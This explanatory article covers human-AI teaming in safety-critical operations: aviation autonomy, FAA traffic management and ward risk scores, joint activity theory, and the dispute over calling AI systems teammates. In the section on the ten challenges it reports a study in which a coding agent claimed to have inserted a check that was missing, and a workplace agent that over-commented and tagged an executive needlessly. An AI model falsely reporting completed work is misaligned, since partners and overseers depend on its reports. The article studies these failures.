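# Human-AI teaming in safety-critical operations: what joint activity design requires of people and machines

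## Human-AI teams in safety-critical work

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US research review written with military operations in mind, adopts an older definition of a human-AI team: one or more people and one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. Researchers have studied human crews in the field since the 1950s, including on nuclear submarines and at Antarctic stations, and the proposal to treat an AI system as a crew member goes back at least to the 1990s. The subject has become more pressing as AI systems enter aviation, medicine, control rooms, defence and rescue work, where a mistake can kill and people may have very little time to catch it.

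### Basic terms

Work is safety-critical when a failure can kill or seriously injure someone, and time-critical when the right action loses its value if it comes late. The two often occur together, as when an air traffic controller watches two aircraft converge, but an engineer inspecting a turbine blade does safety-critical work and may have hours to do it. Time pressure limits how people can check a machine's output, because most checks, such as looking at the raw data or asking a colleague, take time.

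Automation is a machine performing a function that a person would otherwise perform. Autonomy is how independently a person or a machine carries out a function. It is always relative, and the National Academies committee asks from whom the person or machine has autonomy, and to do what. A spacecraft that puts itself into a protective "safe mode" when its sensors detect a fault has high autonomy for that action, even if the logic behind it is simple. A person who may take an action only when ordered to has low autonomy for it. A machine can therefore be highly autonomous without using AI, and an AI system may have no autonomy to act.

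An AI system is software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output such as a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. Most current systems rely on machine learning, in which developers fit a model to many examples instead of writing out its rules. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions and adjusts them as the situation changes. In decision support, by contrast, the software supplies information or a recommendation, and a person decides what to do with it.

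Human oversight means that people monitor a system, can intervene in what it does and answer for the result. How much this demands of them varies. US Department of Defense policy requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", but it does not require anyone to control the weapon in real time. A NATO working group, whose conclusions the National Academies committee reports, set more specific conditions for what it called meaningful human control. The person must have freedom of choice, be able to affect the system's behaviour, have time to do so, understand the situation and be able to predict what the system will do. Someone who formally has the final say may meet only the first condition. Officials and manufacturers now say that humans make the decisions in many systems, and the NATO conditions can be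 used to examine that claim.

### What AI partners do in late 2026

Learned systems that fly the whole aircraft are being tested. Merlin, a US company, has installed one in a Cessna Caravan, a small single-engine aeroplane. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a demonstration flight in Rhode Island. A mock air traffic controller gave spoken instructions, a language-processing model interpreted them, and a synthetic voice replied over the radio. The test pilot kept his hands off the controls. When he said "Authorize", the aircraft began turning to its new course, and the system later flew the approach and landing in a slight crosswind. Merlin (2026) announced in August that it had passed a certification stage in New Zealand, which confirms that engineers have tested the flight control and communication software against its requirements. The company and the regulator had also agreed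 on what evidence would show that the language processing is safe. The final stages of certification remained. Merlin's chief executive told CNN that pilotless passenger flights are still far away, and the president of the largest North American pilots' union said that technology would never substitute for the pilots on board.

Air traffic management has gone further, at least in planning routes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, began using Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) software around Washington on 21 September 2026 and extended it to all 22 en route control centres on 10 November. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion and recommend routes and departure times. It is used by traffic managers, who oversee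 the overall flow of traffic. In an interview that appeared as KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), the head of Air Space Intelligence, the company that makes SMART, insisted that keeping aircraft apart remains the controllers' job. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, likewise calls the software a planning layer and states that controllers "remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated".

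Several people handle a SMART recommendation before any aircraft changes course. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and forward recommendations to a national command centre in Virginia, which sends them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to adopt them. Airlines then receive the new route and can also decline it. Delta Air Lines told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that Atlanta-area facilities had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations (*Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*, 2026). That figure shows how often managers agreed with the recommendations, but not whether they were right to accept the 50 or turn down the other eight. In the FAA's early results, 180 rerouted flights saved an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each, but these figures measure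 efficiency and provide little evidence about safety.

SMART is in use but still under validation. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the agency was validating the tool with airlines and had kept it separate from the systems that controllers use. Lawmakers objected that the national expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. Bedford named no benchmarks when asked which ones would show that the tool was ready to expand. The controllers' union told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it had taken no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation and could not speak to its effect on controllers. A related tool from the same company has a longer record in airline operations centres, where dispatchers plan and follow flights from the ground. In OPB's *The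 FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), a manager at Alaska Airlines recalls that it took a while to convince dispatchers there that the tool was a decision aid that would not "run rogue".

Hospital wards have used learned risk scores for years. One such score, eCART, uses 27 vital signs and laboratory values to estimate a patient's risk from 0 to 100. *Data vs. Intuition* examines hospital records of ward patients from 2019 to 2021, in which nurses also recorded whether they thought a high-risk patient seemed stable. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues note in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026) that such scores struggle to capture nurses' concerns. A newer system, CONCERN, is designed to infer those concerns from patterns in nurses' documentation. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate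 to Save Lives* describes a year-long trial of the system with more than 60,000 patients. According to Patient Safety Solutions, staff see a green, yellow or red rating that the software updates every hour. Nurses and the software depend on each other, since nurses consult a rating that their own notes helped to produce. If nurses came to rely on the rating and wrote less, the model would presumably have less data to work with. At Duke Regional Hospital, a system logged 119 notifications in five departments between January and March 2026, while staff were still deciding who should respond and how, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation.

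In military aviation the human partner may be far from the machine. On 19 November 2026 operators on the ground in Tennessee directed a Black Hawk helicopter that took off, landed and followed the terrain at 300 feet without a pilot's help. They sent it commands to hold from more than 45 nautical miles away, according to AVweb's *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance*. The developer, Near Earth Autonomy, intends the aircraft to carry cargo without a crew or continuous contact with the ground. The flight was a trial, and more demonstrations are due in 2027. Merlin's work for US Special Operations Command on the C-130J, a large transport aircraft, is at an earlier stage. AVweb's *Merlin Receives $8.9 Million for C-130J Autonomous Flight Program* reports that simulated flights and studies of how crews interact with the system will come first, and that the company has given no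 date for flight demonstrations. Merlin also plans a casualty evacuation flight in Morocco. According to AVweb's *Merlin To Test Autonomous Caravan for Military Casualty Evacuations*, a Caravan with no pilot aboard would collect simulated casualties and continue along an authorised route if communications failed. Nobody on the ground could correct the aircraft during such an interruption, so people must decide beforehand what it should do.

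### How a learned system differs from an autopilot

A conventional autopilot holds a heading or altitude, or follows a programmed route, using control rules that engineers wrote. Mykel Kochenderfer, who studies autonomous systems at Stanford University, told CNN that cockpit automation has so far worked "within a narrowly defined scope", while newer AI systems are meant to handle a broader range of unexpected situations. A wider scope relieves the pilot of more work but makes it harder to tell where the machine's competence ends, which the pilot most needs to know when deciding whether to step in.

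Failures are also harder to foresee. To certify conventional software, engineers trace each requirement to a part of the design and test that part. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that some AI systems acquire their capability "by learning rather than design", so they lack the engineering principles that guide an ordinary design. The agency's *Technical Discipline* page concludes that traditional design assurance cannot establish the safety of such systems. A developer can measure how often a learned model errs on a set of test cases, but it is much harder to list in advance the situations in which it will err, because no written rule defines them, and a user cannot look them up in a manual.

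An AI system's behaviour can also change over time. The FAA separates learned AI, which stays fixed once in operation, from learning AI, which keeps adapting. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, from Military & Aerospace Electronics, quotes the agency's warning that learning AI may change "in a manner that degrades performance". Even a fixed system changes when its developer retrains it and issues a new version. A nurse who has learned over a year which alerts to doubt may then be relying on experience of the old version.

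The last difference is conversation. A pilot who dials 5,000 feet into an autopilot has given an instruction with one meaning. A spoken instruction can be misheard or misunderstood, so radio procedure has long used the readback, in which the pilot repeats the controller's instruction so that the controller can correct any error. Merlin's system also speaks on the radio, and on the Rhode Island flight the test pilot's "Authorize" added a further check before the turn. A fluent reply may still lead a listener to assume more understanding than the words show.

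Some people in the industry think that talk of a new kind of partner is overblown. Panellists in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* described machine learning in aviation as a focused tool for particular functions, and one pointed out that the autopilot was already a form of autonomy. This is fair for much of what is now in service. SMART makes predictions and does not generate text, a ward score is a number or a colour, and both have a narrow scope. But like Merlin's pilot, they make errors that are difficult to anticipate, and a new version can change their behaviour. These are the two features that most trouble the people who depend on them.

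### What the partners need to know about each other

Scientific American reports a case from an American emergency room in which the hospital's AI system flagged a woman for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which early treatment is vital. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told a nurse named Hart to start intravenous fluids at once, as the protocol required. Hart examined the patient and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused.

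The alert may have been right about the infection, but suppose it was wrong because long-standing kidney disease had raised a laboratory value that the model counted as a sign of sepsis. To discount the score, Hart would have had to know which values had raised it and how reliable it was for patients on dialysis. He would also have needed a way to enter the fact he could see at the bedside into the software before anyone acted on the alert. The charge nurse would have had to know that a prediction of sepsis is not a judgement that fluids are safe for this patient. Better prediction would not have solved that last problem, because a model that was never wrong about sepsis would still have triggered the same order for any dialysis patient who had it.

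The National Academies committee judged that human-AI teams will not outperform people or machines working alone unless the people can understand and predict the AI system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output and control it in time. Hart's case adds a requirement for the machine, which must be able to take in what the people know. Hart had no way to add what he knew about the patient to the alert, and he could correct the course of treatment only by disobeying an instruction.

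In joint activity, two or more parties intend to act together, and what each does depends on what the others do. Research on joint activity recommends starting the design with these dependencies. For a nurse working with software, the designer first asks what the nurse must learn from the software, what the software must receive from the nurse, and how anyone will notice when one of these is missing. The designer then asks what the nurse and the software can each do alone.

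## What makes work a joint activity

The theory behind joint activity design began as an account of conversation. In *Using language*, the Stanford psychologist Clark (1996) argued that talking is more like dancing a waltz than sending a telegraph, because speaker and listener adjust to each other as they go. A speaker can get a point across only if the listener attends, identifies the words and works out what they mean while the speaker is still talking. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extended this account to teamwork in general and then to automation. They argue mostly from cases, including relay races, driving in traffic and the coaching of school football teams, and did not test experimentally whether teams that meet their requirements for joint activity perform better.

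### The two criteria

Klein and colleagues treat the parties' intention to work together and their dependence on each other's actions as separate criteria for joint activity.

Two musicians who play their parts of a duet in separate rooms may hit every note, but they are not playing a duet, because neither can slow down in response to the other. Clark gives a subtler example, in which he plays his part of a Mozart duet twice on an electronic keyboard, once alone and once while a friend plays the other part. Someone who heard only Clark's part through earphones might notice no difference. Yet in the second performance, he and his friend had to settle together when to begin, how fast to go and how loudly to play. Clark calls his playing with the friend a participatory action and his playing alone an autonomous one. Inspecting one person's output is therefore not enough to tell whether work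 was joint.

Two researchers who each write half of a paper and then staple the halves together share a purpose, but they work in parallel. Their work becomes joint if the second author reads the first half, finds that it defines a key term differently, and asks for a change. Klein and colleagues say that army units also work in parallel, even under a shared schedule, when they set out on related missions and have no further contact.

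For an activity to be joint, people whose actions depend on one another must also intend to act together. Clark borrows a case from the economist Thomas Schelling in which people enter an auditorium one at a time. The first sits a third of the way back, everyone else politely sits further back, and the front rows stay empty. Each later choice depends on earlier ones, but nobody set out to fill the hall together, and everyone might have preferred a different result.

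How much the partners must share is less settled. *Social Actions, Social Commitments* (Clark, 2006) defines joint activities by the goals that participants believe they share. Klein and colleagues require less. They treat motorway drivers as coordinating under a shared agreement when each gives way a little so that everyone can travel safely, even though the drivers have different destinations and will probably never meet. Philosophers also disagree about what a shared intention is. According to *Psychological research on joint action*, Michael Bratman holds that ordinary individual intentions can be enough if their contents interlock in the right way. This view would make the first criterion easier to apply, since an observer could ask what each party intends and whether the plans fit together, without looking for an intention that belongs to the group.

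### The Basic Compact

The parties to a joint activity agree, usually tacitly, to take part and to do the work of coordinating. Klein and colleagues call this agreement the Basic Compact. Each party gives up some of its own short-term goals, stays reasonably predictable, looks for and repairs misunderstandings, and tells the others before dropping out. Even two people arguing angrily keep to such a compact as long as they want the argument to continue.

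Their main illustration is a convoy of two cars, simplified from an example by Cohen and Levesque. Bob wants to drive home from a party but does not know the way. Alice does, and she is going somewhere near his home. Bob could just follow her car, but he would lose her as soon as she ran a red light or darted through traffic. If Alice knows that he is following, she drives more slowly, stays behind clusters of cars and avoids a shorter route that would be hard to follow. She arrives later than she would have alone.

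Suppose instead that a friend arranges the convoy and tells Alice that Bob will follow, but Bob never learns whether she agreed. When Alice turns down several side streets, Bob may decide that she is lost and stop following, leaving her to circle back and look for him. If Bob takes a wrong turn, Alice may drive off because she thinks he now recognises the area. Both conclusions are sensible given what each of them knows.

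An exact definition of common ground shows what the friend's message lacks. For Clark (1996), in *Common ground*, a chapter of the same book, a proposition *p* is common ground in a group if there is some basis *b* that meets three conditions:

1. everyone in the group has the information that *b* holds;
2. *b* indicates to everyone that everyone has this information;
3. *b* indicates *p* to everyone.

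If Alice and Bob agree at the door to drive in convoy, their conversation is such a basis. Both took part in it, both know the other did, and both learned from it that there will be a convoy. If Alice agrees only in front of the friend, the first condition fails, because Bob does not know she has agreed. If the friend then reports back to Bob, the second may still fail, because Alice does not know Bob has heard.

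Once the two drivers have agreed to travel in convoy, either may still leave, but only after signalling to the other. Otherwise the one who stays keeps slowing down, waiting or searching for a partner who has gone. Similarly, a driver rushing a passenger to hospital can switch on the hazard lights to warn others not to expect normal driving for now. In some work a warning is not enough. In Clark's example, two porters carrying a passenger in a sedan chair must lift and lower it together, so if one lets go, the passenger falls even if he announced that he was leaving.

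Commitments can also keep people in work they ought to leave. Clark reinterprets Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another man what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. The usual explanation is that the volunteers obeyed authority. Clark points out that by the fourteenth question a volunteer had made about a hundred small commitments with the experimenter, who refused every attempt to negotiate a way out. In one standard version 65 per cent went on to give the maximum shock, against 20 per cent when the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone. Clark presumes that there was less negotiation by telephone, though an absent experimenter may simply have carried less authority. He also cites Modigliani and Rochat, who analysed transcripts and found that volunteers who objected early were more likely to stop early.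 Hart, the nurse who refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient, also objected early, before treatment began.

The compact varies in strength, and partners have to keep renewing it. Klein and colleagues expect it to be hard to maintain in teams divided by distance or culture, such as international peacekeeping missions. Some teams that know they have this difficulty choose simpler plans.

### What coordination requires

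Willing partners still need to anticipate each other. Klein and colleagues call this interpredictability, and it covers what a partner will do, how long they will take, and how difficult they will find a task. A shared procedure helps, partly because it makes inaction informative. If the procedure tells a lookout to call when a ship appears, silence suggests that there is no ship. People often predict that others will react as they would themselves. Klein and colleagues find this reasonable in many settings, but less powerful than imagining the situation from the other person's position.

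Partners can predict each other largely because they share common ground, which also lets them be brief. Klein and colleagues describe two anaesthetists during an operation on a blood vessel in the brain. While the senior one was out of the room, the patient's heart slowed down. The junior doctor corrected it, and the heart then beat too fast. The senior doctor came back, glanced at the monitors and said "Nice and tachycardic" (too fast). "Better than nice and bradycardic" (too slow), the junior replied. From this reply, the senior doctor understood what had happened, and the two could start looking for the cause. Both of them knew the medicine, the patient and the reading on the screen, and each knew that the other did. Partners must keep checking their common ground, because it weakens whenever they see different things or wrongly assume that the other already knows something.

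Joint activity also requires directability, which is the ability of partners to change what the others are doing as conditions and priorities change. Without it, someone might foresee a colleague's mistake but be unable to prevent it. However, directability can make prediction harder, because a partner who changes course for one colleague may surprise another who has not heard about the change.

### Phases, signals and coordination devices

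Partners coordinate one phase at a time. Each phase has an entry, a body of action and an exit, and large phases contain smaller ones. Writing a paper together, for example, includes agreeing on an outline. In a relay race, the baton pass is a phase. The waiting runner begins to accelerate before the baton arrives, the two exchange it at close to full speed, and the first runner drops out once the second has it. The runners signal the exact moment of the exchange to each other, because a coach who tried to call it would only confuse them.

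Exits from a phase are particularly difficult because each partner needs evidence that the phase is over, just as someone who presses a lift button wants to see it light up. In Clark's example of two people ending a telephone call, one says "right", the other says "okay", they confirm when they will next meet, and they say goodbye before hanging up. These steps take a few seconds and give either person a chance to raise something they have forgotten.

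Partners use signals to mark such transitions, to show what they intend, and to let each other know when they are in difficulty or want to change course. A signal, in Clark's sense, is any deliberate action that one person uses to communicate something to another. Words and gestures count, as does a deliberate silence when the other person expects an answer. A driver who sees trouble ahead may pump the brakes to warn the driver behind.

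A signal works only if the partner notices it, and people can give full attention to only one thing at a time. The sender therefore has to judge whether the partner can be interrupted. Klein and colleagues cite research on aviation accidents to which interruptions contributed. For example, an air traffic controller might ask pilots for information in the middle of a checklist, and the pilots then miss a critical step. Mission controllers at the Johnson Space Center handled this better by listening to another team's audio channel before calling a colleague on that team, so they could judge how busy the colleague was. This reduced unnecessary interruptions, but it was possible only because controllers could hear the other team at work.

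Partners can signal less when something else leads them to expect the same next move. Klein and colleagues take four coordination devices from Clark, who shows them at work in recordings of pairs assembling a television stand:

- *Agreement* is explicit. One partner, Burton, suggested doing the top piece next, and the other, Ann, said "Okay".
- *Convention* is a rule or custom from outside the activity. Several other pairs took it for granted that the man was in charge, which saved discussion but had nothing to do with who was better at building furniture.
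- *Precedent* arises during the activity itself. After Ann had put in one peg, both assumed that she would put in the next.
- *Salience* means that the state of the work makes the next move obvious. When Burton picked up the top piece, it was plain that he would attach it to the part Ann was holding.

In surgery, exposing a structure can show the whole team what comes next. Klein and colleagues expect experienced teams to rely mainly on salience of this kind because it requires little talk. *Coordinating Joint Action in a Real-Life Joint Activity* (Zheng, 2022) likewise distinguishes coordination through speech and gesture from coordination through the actions themselves. A coordination device works only if it gives the partners a shared basis in Clark's sense. For example, a nurse who joins an operation in its second hour does not share the precedents that the team set in the first.

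### The joint action ladder

Klein and colleagues use Clark's joint action ladder to distinguish the points at which a message can fail. The recipient must attend to the message, perceive its content, understand it and act on it. If someone emails a colleague to ask for the figures for a report, the colleague may not notice the email, may open it without reading the details, may think of the wrong figures, or may understand the request and do nothing.

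Each rung is necessary for the one above but does not guarantee it. Success at a higher rung is therefore usually good evidence of success at the lower ones. If the colleague sends the right figures, the sender can conclude that the request arrived and made sense. A reply that the figures are confidential is equally good evidence, because the colleague must have understood the request to refuse it on those grounds. The sender can still be wrong, for instance if the colleague sends the figures every month and never opened the email.

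It is risky to assume that someone who has received a signal has understood it or will act on it. A delivery receipt shows only that an email arrived, so a sender who treats the matter as settled is assuming that the colleague read it, understood it and will act on it. A readback in aviation is somewhat better evidence, because a pilot who repeats an instruction has at least perceived the words. But the pilot may not have grasped its purpose, and the controller still has to see the aircraft turn. Likewise, a nurse who silences an alarm has noticed it but may not have taken in which patient it concerns.

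Nobody can check every rung for every message, and Klein and colleagues accept that people must assume success much of the time to get anything done. Speakers can reduce the risk of assuming wrongly by watching for signs of trouble. Clark and Krych (2004) contrast accounts in which speakers monitor only themselves with accounts in which they also monitor their listeners. Only speakers who monitor their listeners can notice a puzzled look in time to rephrase.

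### Coordination costs

All this signalling, waiting and checking takes time. Klein and colleagues list four coordination costs, and the table applies them to an example with invented numbers. An engineer working alone needs 40 minutes to test a control circuit for a fault. A second engineer joins, and they divide the tests equally, so each has 20 minutes of testing.

| Coordination cost | In the example | Minutes added (invented) |
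|---|---|---|
| Synchronisation: waiting for a partner to finish | One engineer cannot restore the power until the other has finished a test | 5 |
| Communication: managing the handoff between partners | They agree who tests what and pass readings to each other | 6 |
| Redirection: continuing in the old direction until everyone hears of a change | The control room changes the priority, and the message reaches one engineer late | 4 |
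| Diagnosis: tracing a problem when several parties could have caused it | Two readings conflict, and the fault could lie in the circuit, a meter or a misunderstanding | 7 |

Coordination takes 22 minutes in total, so the pair finish in 42 minutes, two minutes later than one engineer alone, and use 84 minutes of staff time instead of 40. When the work is split equally, a second person speeds up the job only if coordination takes less than half the time one person would need, which here is 20 minutes. Two engineers who knew each other's habits might cut communication to three minutes and diagnosis to two, and would then finish in 34 minutes.

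Klein and colleagues make the same point with a relay race. A team could station 24 fresh runners around a 400-metre track, but it would lose more time in the handoffs than it gained from having fresh runners. Cutting back on coordination can be counterproductive too, because partners who exchange too few signals are more likely to lose track of each other. Besides speed, Klein and colleagues mention resilience as a reason to work together, since partners with different knowledge can catch each other's errors. If a missed fault in the circuit could kill someone, having a partner check it might be worth two extra minutes.

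### Parallel work, supervision and tools

In parallel work, people may share a purpose, a deadline and an employer, but none of them has to adjust to what the others are doing. This is often better because it avoids most of the effort of coordinating. It becomes dangerous when people wrongly believe their tasks are independent, as when two teams repair different parts of a plant that share a power supply.

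In supervision, one person watches another's work and can correct it. Klein and colleagues compare automation to a five-year-old who helps with the dishes. The parent washes less but has to watch more, and may not save any effort. Supervision can be part of a joint activity if each side influences the other. A lead surgeon decides what the team does next, but bases the decision on what the assistants do and report, and the assistants prepare for the surgeon's next step. An inspector who only passes or rejects finished parts does not work jointly with the people who make them.

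Clark's examples also help separate partners from tools. A lumberjack who cuts a log with an ordinary saw acts alone, while two lumberjacks using a two-handled saw act jointly because each must pull and yield in time with the other. In both cases the saw affects what the people do, and they adapt to how it cuts. But dependence alone does not make the saw a partner, because it has no intentions and no commitment to warn them before it breaks. Whether an AI system could ever meet the two criteria is disputed.

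### The limits of conversation as a model

Conversation is a natural starting point for understanding much safety-critical work. Bangerter and Clark (2003), in *Navigating joint projects with dialogue*, cite research on how people use language in emergency calls, airport control rooms and ship operations. Klein and colleagues warn, however, that any single analogy can mislead. Conversation is a good model for taking turns and building something together, but a poor one for following a plan or taking orders from a leader. It also leaves out work that needs precise synchronisation, such as a relay race, where a team trains hard to perform a tight sequence of actions.

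Partners in a joint activity may have no time to confirm each step. *Coordinating Joint Action* (Butterfill, 2017) gives the example of a couple clinking plastic beakers, who have to bring their hands to the same place at the same moment. Two paramedics lifting a casualty face the same problem with more at stake. They can agree beforehand to lift on a count of three, but during the lift they must respond to the weight and to each other's movements faster than they could talk about them. Such partners still need to predict each other and share common ground, but they have to learn to do both mostly beforehand, in training and planning.

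Surgery has also been a difficult case for the theory. Koschmann and LeBaron (2003) ran into problems when they tried to apply Clark's account of how speakers and listeners establish understanding to a recorded fragment of abdominal surgery performed with a camera inside the patient. One fragment cannot refute a general theory, but the problems are relevant here because Klein and colleagues use surgery as an example throughout their argument.

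## Can a machine be a teammate?

An agent that runs on a language model, an AI system that generates text, is harder to classify than a saw because it can set out a plan, report that a step is finished and ask a colleague for a decision. Several companies now market such agents as "teammates". Researchers disagree about whether the word is accurate, and some think it is harmful even as a figure of speech.

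### The sceptical argument

The case against machine teammates starts from the theory of joint activity itself:

1. Every party to a joint activity must intend to act with the others and be able to bind itself to the Basic Compact.
2. A machine does not intend anything.
3. A machine cannot bind itself.
4. Therefore a machine cannot be a party to a joint activity.

Lacking either ability would be enough to disqualify a machine as a teammate. Anyone who argues that machines can be teammates must show that machines have both abilities, or that joint activity does not require them.

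Whether machines have intentions depends on what counts as an intention. If an intention requires a conscious wish, an agent would have to be conscious to have one, and there is no accepted test for consciousness. Bratman's view is less demanding and requires only individual intentions that interlock. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that choose a sequence of actions, set intermediate goals and revise the sequence as results come in. This is much of what an intention does for a person. But even an agent that plans well would fail Bratman's condition if it never adjusted its plan to its partner's.

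The premise about binding is harder to reject. A person who breaks a promise can lose a colleague's trust or a job, and a machine has nothing comparable to lose. Engineers can make some commitments firmer than a promise, such as by building an autopilot that cannot disconnect without sounding a warning. But that commitment belongs to the engineers and the organisation that operates the aircraft, and it covers only the circumstances they planned for.

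A more radical reply is that joint activity doesn't require intentions or promises at all. On this functional view, a machine that reliably behaves as the compact requires is a partner for every practical purpose. A sceptic can answer that intention keeps human partners coordinating in situations nobody has rehearsed. If the intercom fails, a co-pilot who wants the captain to stay informed will find another way to pass on a warning. A machine's good behaviour in tests is evidence only about similar conditions. Defenders of the functional view can accept this, but they must then limit the partnership to conditions in which the machine has been shown to behave properly.

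In 2004, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw, Hoffman and Feltovich judged that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter into a Basic Compact as fully as people do, but they thought some agents might manage a restricted version. Such an agent would be a team member in the way a young child or a novice can be, taking words literally and missing nuances.

### The ten challenges

The same five researchers set out ten challenges that a machine must meet to be a "team player". They fall into four groups.

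| Group | What the machine must do |
|---|---|
| Commitment and goals | Enter into a Basic Compact; negotiate goals; plan collaboratively, with every plan open to revision |
| Understanding the partner | Model what the others intend and are doing; interpret their signals |
| Being understood and steered | Be predictable; be directable; make its status and intentions obvious |
| Attention and effort | Help direct attention to what matters; help keep coordination costs down |

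Two studies show how language-model agents cope with these demands. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 users of an agent that worked in the chats, documents and bug trackers of more than 20 teams at a large technology company and could act without being asked. Some of the paper's co-authors had developed the agent, but a separate group of researchers conducted and analysed the interviews. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add its own feature to the same software, usually by changing overlapping code. The agents worked on separate copies and could coordinate only by message. Neither study involved safety-critical work, and the coding agents had no human partners. Khatua and colleagues theorise that agents need the same coordination abilities with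 people as with each other, but their experiment did not test this.

The coding agents rarely negotiated, but in some successful runs one agent proposed alternative ways of dividing the work, and the pair settled on one before acting. Pairs that used GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only 25 per cent of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that had to add both features. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The researchers examined 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 32 per cent of them to broken commitments. In one, an agent promised to insert a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. The Basic Compact requires a partner in difficulty to say so, but this agent reported success, and its partner relied on the missing check.

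Failure to understand the partner was even more common. In 42 per cent of the failures, one agent clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it had not. The workplace agent could at least follow the visible pattern of a conversation. When two people dominated a 1,500-person channel, it nudged them to move to a side thread, and another user approved. But it also mistook lively debate for conflict, offered to arrange a meeting, and took a sarcastic joke seriously. It treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, so it cited old or speculative notes as settled fact. An agent on a hospital ward would make the same mistake if it could not tell a tentative diagnosis from a confirmed one.

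An agent that takes instructions in ordinary language is easier to steer because anyone can type one, but this does not determine whose instructions it should follow. One user compared the workplace agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. When an engineering lead told it in a team-wide channel to stop talking, it messaged the lead separately and asked for such feedback to be given in private. Teams could also use more conventional controls: removing the agent from a chat, limiting whom it could message, or adding a tag that stopped it from reading a document.

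Predicting an agent may be harder than steering it. Klein, Woods and their co-authors warned that making agents more adaptable could make them less predictable. Lou and colleagues argue, though they ran no experiment, that the same agent may follow a different policy from one session to the next because its tools, memory or safety rules have changed. Status reports help only if the partner can check them. Khatua and colleagues therefore recommend that agents back up their claims with verifiable evidence, such as a copy of the code they have agreed to use.

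As an example of a failure to direct attention, the 2004 paper describes automation that compensates for ice on an aircraft's wings without alerting the crew. The pilots may learn of the icing only when the automation reaches its limit, and then take over late or unprepared. Alarms with fixed thresholds are a poor remedy because they usually sound too early or too late. The workplace agent tended to comment too often. Developers lost part of a morning to a batch of its comments about contradictions between documents that were merely successive versions. It also tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs.

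The coding agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication. Their messages reduced clashes between edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. Edits clashed in 29.4 per cent of runs that opened with a plan and 51.5 per cent of the others, so the timing of messages mattered. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four, as one would expect if coordination became harder with more agents.

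### The dispute over the word "teammate"

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman considers the teammate metaphor inaccurate and harmful to design, according to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of frameworks for human-AI collaboration. He prefers the term "powerful tool-like appliances". The review says designers who think of machines as teammates are likely to imitate human sociability and leave responsibility unclear, while those who think of them as "supertools" are likely to put more effort into predictable results and human control.

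Joint activity theory strengthens this criticism. The Basic Compact is usually tacit, so people who hear a machine called a "teammate" may assume the compact applies without asking what the machine will do. A nurse expects a colleague to speak up when a patient is deteriorating, and might take an AI system's silence to mean that the patient is stable.

The workplace study shows how easily such expectations form. The developers instructed the agent to be friendly so that people would treat it as a teammate. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, and a member of that team trusted it more because its sociable manner seemed to show a deeper understanding of people. After the agent's private message to the engineering lead, another user concluded, "It has a feeling." None of this showed that the agent's work was correct. Other users rejected the persona, and one pointed out that the agent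 "can't reject you", so the relationship lacked the stakes of a human one.

Critics also object that talk of collaboration can hide the human labour behind AI systems and give machines credit that belongs to people. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) reports this criticism and cites a survey that suggests how it might happen. Of the US desk workers surveyed, 38 per cent had received "workslop", or poor AI-generated work, and they estimated spending 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. If a manager credits an AI teammate with the time it saved the sender, the recipient's hours go uncounted. Talk of a team can also obscure who was responsible. After a fatal error, saying that "the team" decided does not identify who had the authority and the time to prevent it, which is a separate question from who is legally liable.

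Defenders of the word "teammate" reply that it describes duties and implies nothing about a machine's moral status. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) compares the people who work with military AI to animal handlers, who are in charge and bear responsibility for the outcome. It says that AI systems are not agents, at least not yet, and warns handlers against giving them undue moral weight. It still argues that handlers should regard the systems as teammates, partly so that they take proper care of them, for example by taking part in repairs to learn what went wrong. But the paper also presents "enduring camaraderie" and a trust that goes beyond performance as desirable. Critics fear this attachment, which might make a soldier slower to switch off a faulty system. The defence is more convincing when it keeps to practical duties, but designers can adopt all of those without calling the machine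 a teammate.

Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees, of whom 732 rated 75 qualities in a human co-worker and 802 rated the same qualities in an AI. Respondents disagreed about whether an AI should be warm, take the initiative or take responsibility for outcomes, so calling a system a teammate will lead different users to expect different things. Qadri and colleagues propose treating AI agents as a new kind of organisational actor, with their own permissions, code of conduct and place in the hierarchy.

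### Which groupings count as teams

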